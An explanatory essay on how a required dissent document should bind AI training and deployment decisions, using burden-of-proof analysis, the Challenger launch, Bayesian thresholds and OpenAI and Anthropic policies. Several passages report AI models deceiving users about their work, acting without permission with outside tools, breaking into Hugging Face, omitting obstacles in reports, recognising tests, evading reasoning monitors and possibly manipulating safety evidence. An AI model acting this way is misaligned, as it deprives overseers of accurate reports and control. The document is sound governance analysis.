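# How a Mandated Case Against an AI System Should Bind the Decision to Train or Deploy It

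## What the case against is and the four ways it can count

A case against is a document that sets out the strongest argument against training an AI model further or deploying it. Companies that build advanced AI already write documents explaining why a model is safe enough to use. Some proposals for governing these companies would also require a case against before every decision of a certain kind. That requirement alone doesn't settle how the document affects the approval. The executive who receives it might read it and carry on. The company might instead require a written answer from her, send the decision to a board, or stop the project unless a large majority of the board votes to go ahead. The decision rule determines which of these happens.

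### The decision and the people who make it

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to let it do much of the company's alignment research, which looks for ways to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend and ways to check that this has worked. The model would help build the methods that people use to keep later models safe, including its own successors. If it did this work badly or slanted it, the damage might not surface until several models later. AI systems have also produced part of the evidence that the new model is safe, by running some of the tests, grading the answers and drafting some of the analysis.

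The company is imaginary, but its decision resembles real ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI to speed up its own research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as assistants, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. With this waiting period, Anthropic treats using a model inside the company as a separate decision from releasing it to customers.

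In the imaginary company, the team that wants to go ahead is the proposer and writes the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" in a given setting. It consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Here the objective might be that the model will not sabotage the research, and the scope might be a list of permitted tasks under human monitoring. An objective can also be numerical. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

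The dissent author writes the case against. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes "paper safety", in which a badly done safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps its own conclusion. Someone whose job is to find flaws in the safety case might prevent that. The closest equivalent in safety engineering is the risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues have suggested that reviewers of frontier AI read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who designed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a fair warning against claiming that the case against is an established engineering practice. British nuclear regulation has had formal safety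 cases since 1965, but pairing them with risk cases has no comparable record. Because risk cases were designed to stand alone, their history cannot settle whether the pairing would work in an AI company.

The usual decider, whose approval lets the project go ahead, is one executive under a board of seven. The dissent author is one employee from outside the proposer's team. Besides his arguments, he records a dissent verdict, which is his own graded conclusion, such as "do not proceed". The verdict is recorded separately because the company has told him to argue one side, so a reader cannot tell from how strongly he argues whether he would stop the project himself.

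The company can make a wrongful approval, which lets an unsafe model go ahead, or a wrongful block, which stops or delays a safe one. In this example, a wrongful block also harms safety because it slows the alignment research.

### Four decision rules

Every decision rule has a default outcome, which is what happens if nobody takes the further step the rule requires. It also places the burden of proof on someone, who loses if the question stays unsettled.

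| What the decider must do to proceed | What happens if nobody acts | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory: the executive receives the case against, then approves | Her approval stands without any reply to the case against | The dissent author, who has to talk the executive out of it |
| Written answer: the executive answers the case against in writing, then approves | The project waits for the answer | Both sides: the executive must produce an answer, but the dissent author must still persuade her |
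| Escalation: a majority of the board approves | The project waits for the board's vote | The proposer, who has to persuade four of the seven members |
| Veto: a supermajority of the board votes to go ahead anyway | The veto stands and the project stops | The proposer, who has to persuade more than a bare majority |

An escalation trigger is a condition that moves the decision from the executive to the board. A verdict of "do not proceed" could be one. An override is a vote to go ahead despite a veto, and a supermajority is any required share of votes higher than a simple majority.

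Suppose the dissent author mainly argues that the model may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The proposer disagrees, and neither side can prove its point. Under the advisory rule, the executive can approve while still unsure. Under the written-answer rule, she can also approve, but must first record her reasons, which colleagues can read and which may embarrass her later. Under the escalation rule, the board decides instead. If it splits four to three in favour, the project goes ahead under escalation but stops under a veto rule that requires five votes to proceed.

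The defaults in the table are the natural ones for each rule, but a company could write others. For example, it could send the board the case against and let the project start unless the board objects within two weeks. People would still call that escalation, but it would put the burden back on the dissent author, who would need to persuade four busy board members to act before the deadline.

### Producing evidence and persuading the decider

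Lawyers usefully divide the burden of proof into two duties. The party with the duty to produce evidence must offer some before the decider will consider the point at all. The party with the duty to persuade loses if the decider is still undecided once all the evidence is in. The standard of proof is how sure the decider must be to count the duty to persuade as met, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

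Either side can be given the duty to produce evidence, regardless of which side loses if the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the dissent author worries that the model recognised its tests. If he has the duty to produce evidence, he must run new experiments, which require access to the model, computing time and probably several weeks. If the proposer has it, the dissent author need only raise a credible question, and the proposer must then investigate.

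One practical reason to make the proposer produce the evidence is that the proposer has it. METR could check Anthropic's claims about automated research because Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains. The public gets less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. A dissent author with only the public version would have had little evidence to produce.

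Safety cases conventionally place the burden of persuasion on those arguing for safety, and Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe unless somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. But this convention only covers how to write the document, and people can reverse the burden in a meeting without noticing.

### The night before the Challenger launch

This seems to have happened on 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reconstructed the evening from testimony. NASA's normal reviews put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the reviews then moved up through NASA's management from Level IV to Level I, the highest.

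Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. The forecast for the launch hour was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53. In an evening teleconference with NASA, the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold, hardened rings would seal too slowly. He said that inspectors had found jet-black grease between the rings after the 53-degree flight. Another participant replied that hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked, and he had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, nevertheless recommended in writing against a launch below 53 degrees.

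Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until, by his account, they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the final decision. At about 11 o'clock, Thiokol reported that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

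Boisjoly quoted a colleague's summary of the meeting: "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his recommendation, gave the same explanation, testifying that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realised only days later that this reversed the usual position. The engineers had both duties. They had to produce numbers they had spent months trying to get, and they lost when the numbers they did have left the matter open. Brian Russell, another Thiokol veteran, told The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that proving the launch unsafe would have meant showing that the joint was going to fail, when the engineers were actually claiming that the cold raised the risk significantly. A claim about raised risk can defeat an assertion that a system is ready, but it can hardly ever prove that the system will fail.

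The NASA managers remembered the evening differently. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those on many earlier flights. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. He also recalled that the caucus had brought out a test result that had not come across clearly before, in which O-rings sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of them. So the shift in the burden may not have been the only reason Thiokol changed its recommendation. Still, Thiokol recommended launching on data it called inconclusive. Under the usual burden, inconclusive data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

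Hardy's remark also meant that Thiokol held something close to a veto. But the veto belonged to the company, so its managers could withdraw it while its engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, confirmed that he had decided not to take the objection to Level II. Mulloy spoke to the Level II manager that night about the weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings, because he regarded that issue as resolved at his own level. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that those who made the launch decision did not know about Thiokol's first written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA had something like a board above the dispute, but nothing obliged anyone to bring the dispute to it.

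### When AI systems helped to produce the evidence

Thiokol's engineers had too little data, but they had no reason to think anyone had manipulated it. The executive in the running example has to consider that the AI system may have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that when AI automates research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect due to the possibility of manipulation". This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

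The passage concerns a threshold that Anthropic treats as met if its models could replace all its researchers, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself. Meeting the threshold is not a finding of danger, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, even though it thought those models had plausibly met the threshold already. Meeting it is, however, a reason to ask where each piece of evidence came from. AI already takes some part in the risk assessment, since Anthropic's *Risk Report*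 (2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

This kind of suspicion makes it more important who bears the burden of proof. If the dissent author must prove manipulation, he is worse off than Boisjoly, because a model that manipulates evidence well leaves him nothing to find. If the proposer must rule out manipulation entirely, no project will ever pass, including those that should. A workable rule has to require less than certainty from the proposer. It might require people to repeat a sample of the tests by hand, or to show that the safety argument still holds without the results that only AI systems have checked.

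The same doubt applies to the case against. A dissent author who has two weeks to read thousands of pages of logs will probably use an AI system to do it, perhaps one closely related to the model under review. If that system were biased toward letting the project go ahead, it could weaken the case without falsifying anything, by leaving out the best argument.

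## How sure to be before going ahead

The executive will seldom be able to settle doubts like these before she has to decide. She needs a way to judge how much doubt is too much, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given everything the executive knows. Let h be the cost of a wrongful approval and d the cost of a wrongful block. Approving a safe model and blocking an unsafe one are the right decisions, so they count as costing nothing. If she approves, she loses h with probability p, and her expected cost is p × h. If she blocks, she loses d with probability 1 − p, and her expected cost is (1 − p) × d. Going ahead is the better choice only if

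p × h < (1 − p) × d, which is the same as p < d/(d + h).

If a wrongful approval is 49 times as bad as a wrongful block, then h = 49d and the threshold is d/50d, or 2%, so the proposer has to convince her that the model is more than 98% likely to be safe. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, which is roughly the standard in civil lawsuits. If a wrongful approval were 999 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.1%.

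Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that launching was unsafe, which amounts to requiring close to 100% certainty before delaying. That would make sense only if waiting for a warmer day were far worse than losing the shuttle and its crew.

Wrongly approving an AI system could do very great harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing its most serious risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose an unsafe model would do $200 billion of damage and a wrongful block would cost $1 billion, a figure invented for the example. The threshold would be 1/201, or about 0.5%. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is the same comparison, but without numbers a reader cannot tell what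 threshold the company uses.

### What the case against tells the executive

Suppose the executive starts out thinking that 5% of models like this one are unsafe. Then someone hands her a case against this one. Should she become more worried?

The company requires a case against the model before every covered decision, so the decision-maker would have received one whether or not the model was safe. The document's existence alone therefore shouldn't make her more worried. Only something more likely to appear when the model is unsafe than when it is safe should raise her estimate of the risk.

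The dissent verdict can do this if the dissent author is free to say he would let the project go ahead. Suppose he says "do not proceed" for 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. These rates and the 5% are invented. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such models.

| Dissent verdict | Unsafe models | Safe models | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not proceed" | 40 | 190 | 17.4% |
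| Anything milder | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds that a model is unsafe start at 1 to 19. "Do not proceed" is four times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, so that verdict multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or a probability of 17.4%. A milder verdict is four times as likely for a safe model, so it divides the starting odds by four, giving 1 to 76, or 1.3%.

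With a threshold of 2%, the executive should stop after a verdict of "do not proceed" and go ahead otherwise. Without a verdict, she would have to stop every project, because the 5% chance that a model is unsafe exceeds the threshold. So the dissent author's main practical effect here is to let projects through. Blocking all 1,000 models would mean a loss of d for each of the 950 safe ones, or 950d. Approving them all would mean a loss of 49d for each of the 50 unsafe ones, or 2,450d. Following the verdicts would mean a loss of 680d, with 190d from wrongful blocks and 490d from ten wrongful approvals.

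If the dissent author always objects, the decision-maker loses this benefit. He then objects to all 50 unsafe models and all 950 safe ones, so the risk stays at 5%. His objections don't help her tell safe models from unsafe ones, even if he thinks he is being careful.

Most of the objections from even a good dissent author will be to safe models. In the table, 190 of his 230 objections are false alarms. An executive would still be wrong to start ignoring him because of that record, since a model he objects to has a 17.4% chance of being unsafe, almost nine times the risk she can accept.

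The arguments in the document can also inform her decision, but she has to judge them by their content, because a capable advocate can write something alarming about any model. The dissent author could say of almost any recent model that it may have recognised its tests, so that claim alone should hardly change how sure she is. It should count for more if he showed that the model behaved worse whenever testers removed the clues that it was being tested, because she would be much less likely to read that about a safe model.

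She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If those test results have already raised her estimate, and his verdict rests entirely on them, she shouldn't also multiply the odds by four for the verdict. The verdict adds most when it draws on evidence she hasn't seen, such as logs only he has read.

The 80% rate also assumes that he can find the problem. He might say "do not proceed" no more often for a model that manipulates evidence well than for a safe one. If he objected to 20% of each kind, a mild verdict would leave the risk at 5%. The lack of an objection is therefore least reassuring about the danger that a model is manipulating evidence.

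### How the standard changes what people propose

So far the executive has taken the model as given. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, argues that a society that wants the best overall results should decide how much evidence courts need to hold someone liable by asking how that requirement changes people's behaviour before they reach court. The usual approach, much like the formula above, asks how likely it is that this defendant did harm and then weighs the two possible mistakes.

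If courts require less evidence for liability, more people who would have done harm will hold back. Kaplow calls this the deterrence benefit. But there is also a chilling effect, because some people will give up harmless and useful activities for fear that a court will mistake them for harmful ones. The best standard balances the two, and Kaplow finds that it depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind familiar rules such as "more likely than not".

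A company that sets a strict threshold should expect some teams with doubtful models to fix them before proposing them, or to drop them. It should also expect other teams to abandon safe models because proving safety would be too expensive. These safe models won't be recorded as wrongful blocks because the company never rejected them. A company that counts only rejected proposals will therefore underestimate how many safe models its standard stops.

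The 5% starting risk also depends on the rule. Suppose the company becomes known for approving almost anything, teams grow careless, and the share of unsafe proposals rises to 10%. With the same dissent author, the risk after a mild verdict is now 2.7%, and the executive should no longer go ahead on the basis of that verdict. If a reputation for strictness instead lowers the share to 2%, the risk after a mild verdict is 0.5%, which is low enough to justify approval.

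The comparison with courts is limited because deterrence works best on people who know their plans are harmful, and a proposer may believe that an unsafe model is safe. A strict standard can still give the proposer a reason to look for evidence early, but it won't make him withdraw a model whose fault he hasn't noticed.

A strict standard can also discourage people from reporting bad news. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy partly because the policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of capability. Under that policy, reaching a higher level required very costly safeguards, or even a pause. Even the right threshold for approval can do harm if the people who have to meet it also decide whether it applies.

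### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a few percentage points, which is an obvious objection to this arithmetic. The developers acknowledge a similar problem with their own methods. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the capability levels that worried it, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

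In the example, a small change in the figures doesn't reverse the decision, so the objection isn't fatal. With a threshold of 2%, the executive should follow the dissent verdict whenever her starting estimate is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. If she keeps the 5% estimate but doubts how bad each error would be, she should follow the verdict whenever a wrongful approval is between about 5 and 76 times as bad as a wrongful block. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about the danger may still agree about what to do. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of these limits lies between their figures.

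The formula is less useful when the possible harm has no clear upper limit. If a wrongful approval could kill everyone, someone can always argue that h is a million times d. The threshold is then one in a million, and no test of a new kind of system could show that the risk is that low. The executive could stop every project forever, but to justify that she would need to believe that stopping does little harm.

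A company might do better to set its threshold for going ahead before anyone proposes a model, and to ask for evidence that people can check, such as a demonstration that the safeguards still work when the model tries to defeat them. These precautions don't produce a probability, but they make it harder for an executive to pick a comfortable one after she has decided what she wants.

### The cost of delay

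Stopping may have drawbacks even for someone who cares only about safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped its earlier implied commitment to pause largely for this reason, although it said the situation had not yet arisen.

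This argument raises d in the formula. In the running example, any safety that the delayed alignment research would have brought counts as a loss. The executive started with h = 49d and a 17.4% risk after "do not proceed". If the loss from delay is twice what she thought, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.9%, and she should still stop. The loss has to be more than ten times what she thought before she should go ahead against the verdict.

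Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the problem is real, but they think a company also loses safety benefits by not pausing. A pause would credibly signal that the developer takes the risks seriously, and it could push governments and rivals to act. They doubt that a company would have the same effect by conceding unacceptable risk in a published report while justifying deployment. They still came to prefer the new policy, because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and considered honesty about this better than a commitment it wouldn't keep.

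Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment.

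OpenAI has accepted delays too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements slow its releases. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

These examples are evidence against assuming that every delay would remove a company from the field, but they don't show that delay is harmless. A six-week delay may matter little when a rival is also slowing down and a great deal when it isn't. A proposer who claims that a block would be disastrous should say how long it would last, what research would stop and why nobody could do that research with an older model. Otherwise he can raise the threshold as far as he likes without evidence that his model is safe.

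### Rivals who may go ahead anyway

A proposer can also argue that h is smaller than it looks. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, blocking this one won't prevent the harm. On this view, only marginal risk counts, which is the risk the company adds to what others will impose anyway.

Suppose a rival would cause the same harm anyway with probability q. Going ahead then adds only (1 − q) × h to the expected damage from an unsafe model, and the threshold becomes d/(d + (1 − q)h). With h = 49d, a q of 50% raises the threshold from 2% to 3.9%. A q of 90% raises it to 16.9%, just below the risk after "do not proceed". A q of 95% raises it to 29%, which is above that risk, so the executive should overrule the dissent author even though she has learned nothing new about the model and has only raised her estimate of q.

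This is a good argument if she is right about the rival and the harm would be the same. Both conditions are hard to meet. If two unsafe models could each cause a separate disaster, releasing the second adds to the risk, and the rival's conduct does little to excuse that. In the running example, the danger is that the model will corrupt this company's own alignment research, which a reckless rival's model wouldn't do. The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies are each 95% sure that the other will go ahead, both can approve models with a risk of almost 29%, although each would have stopped at 2% if it had expected the other to stop.

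OpenAI's 2025 framework restricts the argument by allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Requiring confirmation of what a rival has done is particularly useful because a forecast about a rival is easy to adjust. However, under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not repeat these conditions for that judgment.

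When the framework came out, critics objected to OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system (Fortune, 2025). The conditions address part of that criticism, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the conditions may also change.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Its reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major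 role in the decision, the board must also approve the report.

Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed to get one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If competitors with such models can all make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. So its firm commitments cover the situations in which competitors give it the least reason to hurry.

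Williams and Freund warn that an exception of this kind gives a company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They were writing about Anthropic's earlier policy, but any rule that allows the argument creates the same incentive. A sensible precaution is to make the proposer prove the claim about rivals separately and to record what the decision would have been without it. Readers could then see whether the company thought the model was safe or that its danger no longer mattered.

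Agreement between developers would weaken the argument. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. If each developer could check that the others were following such standards, q would fall and each could justify stopping at a lower level of risk.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

The formula covers only two choices, but the executive can usually also approve a smaller step or wait for another test. Which is better depends largely on whether the company could undo the damage if she were wrong.

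Suppose the new model could work for a month on a few research tasks, with people checking everything it produced. If they could catch and reverse most of the damage, a wrongful approval might be only four times as bad as a wrongful block. The threshold for this trial would then be 20%, so the executive could approve it despite the 17.4% risk that rules out full use. Letting the model train its successor or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would call for a lower threshold, because the damage could be harder to reverse. Even if the company switched off the model on its own computers, it couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded.

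OpenAI says a model moves from research in a closed environment to use by employees and then to outside customers, and needs a safety review before each move. A dissent author can therefore object to the next stage without trying to end the project.

Executives can easily misjudge which steps are reversible. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage by an AI system would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. A company can delete a bad line of code today, but it may be unable to undo the effects after three later models have learned from it. So the higher threshold should apply to a trial only if monitoring would reveal the harm in time to reverse it. If the proposer's evidence for this comes from the model itself, the executive has little reason to treat the trial as reversible.

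Waiting is worthwhile when it could change her decision without too great a loss. Of the 230 models that drew "do not proceed", 40 are unsafe, so blocking them all wrongly blocks 190 safe models, a loss of 190d. A further test might catch 95% of the unsafe models and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones (these figures are also invented). It would pass 2 unsafe models and 171 safe ones, so the risk among those that pass would be about 1.2%, and she could let them go ahead. The two wrongful approvals would account for a loss of 98d and the 19 wrongful blocks for 19d, or 117d in total. That is 73d less than the loss from blocking all 230 models, so the test is worth running if the combined loss from testing and waiting is less than about a third of d per model.

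A weaker test might be useless. If it caught only 90% of the unsafe models, the risk after a pass would be 2.3%, and the executive would have to stop whether the model passed or failed. Before she agrees to wait for a test, she should therefore ask the dissent author which results would change his verdict and work out which would change her decision.

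## When the case against is only advice

So far we have assumed that the executive works out the odds and acts on them. Under an advisory rule, nobody checks whether she does. The dissent author files the case against, and once she has read it, she can give her approval. He carries the burden of persuasion, so she can go ahead even if his case leaves her undecided.

Even this simple rule has to cover a case against that never arrives. If the executive must wait for the document, the dissent author has an unintended veto, because he can stop a project by never submitting it. If she needn't wait, the proposer gains from anything that delays the dissent author. A company could set a deadline, such as ten working days after he receives the complete safety case, and let her decide without the document once the deadline has passed.

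### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI adopted an advisory rule in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The adviser is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group reviews the evidence and may support either side rather than writing a case against, so its recommendation is closer to a dissent verdict.

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group either asks for deeper testing or judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which resembles a safety case and sets out how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient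 and recommend stronger ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. When the group needs a final decision of its own, the chair makes it. Leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", or block a decision by delaying its advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

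Leadership also has the last word on whether safeguards are sufficient, even under the parts of the framework that sound much stricter. If a model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. At the more dangerous Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can therefore combine a demanding standard of proof with an advisory rule. If the advisers believe the proposer has failed to meet the standard, leadership can disagree and approve the model.

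The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. That would turn the group's recommendation into a decision, although leadership would still have picked the group's members.

### What changed during 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". Leadership could satisfy that requirement with a good general argument for the model without answering the group's main objection.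 OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that older framework. Constantin reported that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new framework.

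OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. An adviser would have had little evidence on which to base a warning, since nobody was collecting it. Monitoring gives advisers better evidence but no more power over the decision.

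OpenAI came closest to requiring a case against in September, when it argued in its guidelines for safety cases that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The newsletter thezvi lists "Dissents (pre-mortems)" among the guidelines' contents. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and try to explain why. The guidelines also call for approval by senior leaders, whom the newsletter identifies as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

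If all three have to approve, the dissent is still advice, but it has three chances to persuade somebody who can stop the run. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of being persuaded. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Three senior managers who hear the same briefing and answer to the same chief executive won't judge independently, so the real chance would be lower. For a similar reason, thezvi recommends adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvals aren't concentrated at one level of management.

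The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In the running example, the company wants to use a finished model for alignment research, so guidelines like these would not require a dissent.

OpenAI's November 2026 account covers deployment through safety reviews before internal use and before release to customers. OpenAI says staff may review their conclusions with the Safety Advisory Group. These stages give a critic more chances to object, and an objection to internal use comes early enough to matter in the running example. But they do not by themselves require the group's agreement to go ahead.

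### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Advice can stop a release even when the advisers have no power to block it. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

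The researchers had specific findings about this model, which is the kind of evidence that should change an executive's mind. They could also compare the model with one already in use. Both advantages would help a dissent author who has to persuade somebody.

OpenAI's decision rule is much harder to infer from the episode. Jain explained what the tests had found, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether any senior person argued for going ahead, or who made the final choice. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. If so, the people responsible for the product and for safety may have wanted the same thing, in which case the episode did not test whether an advisory rule works when the decider wants to go ahead.

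OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than it would have by abandoning a whole generation of work. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to train the same base model further. About seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of the next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Those models had problems too. OpenAI reported that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These faults may well be milder than the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but somebody at OpenAI still had to decide that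 they were acceptable. Under an advisory rule, leadership can decide anew what is acceptable for each model.

### How much the advice is worth

The previous calculations assumed that the executive had no view of her own about a particular model. A real executive would read the safety case and form one. Suppose she approves 40% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones when there is no case against the model.

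The dissent author still says "do not proceed" for 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose that his objection makes her somewhat more cautious, so that among the models he objects to, she approves 30% of the unsafe ones and 90% of the safe ones. She treats the other models as before. These figures are invented, and they assume that without his advice she would judge the models he objects to as well as she judges the rest. Her overall approval rates are then

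unsafe models: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

safe models: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 95% = 94%.

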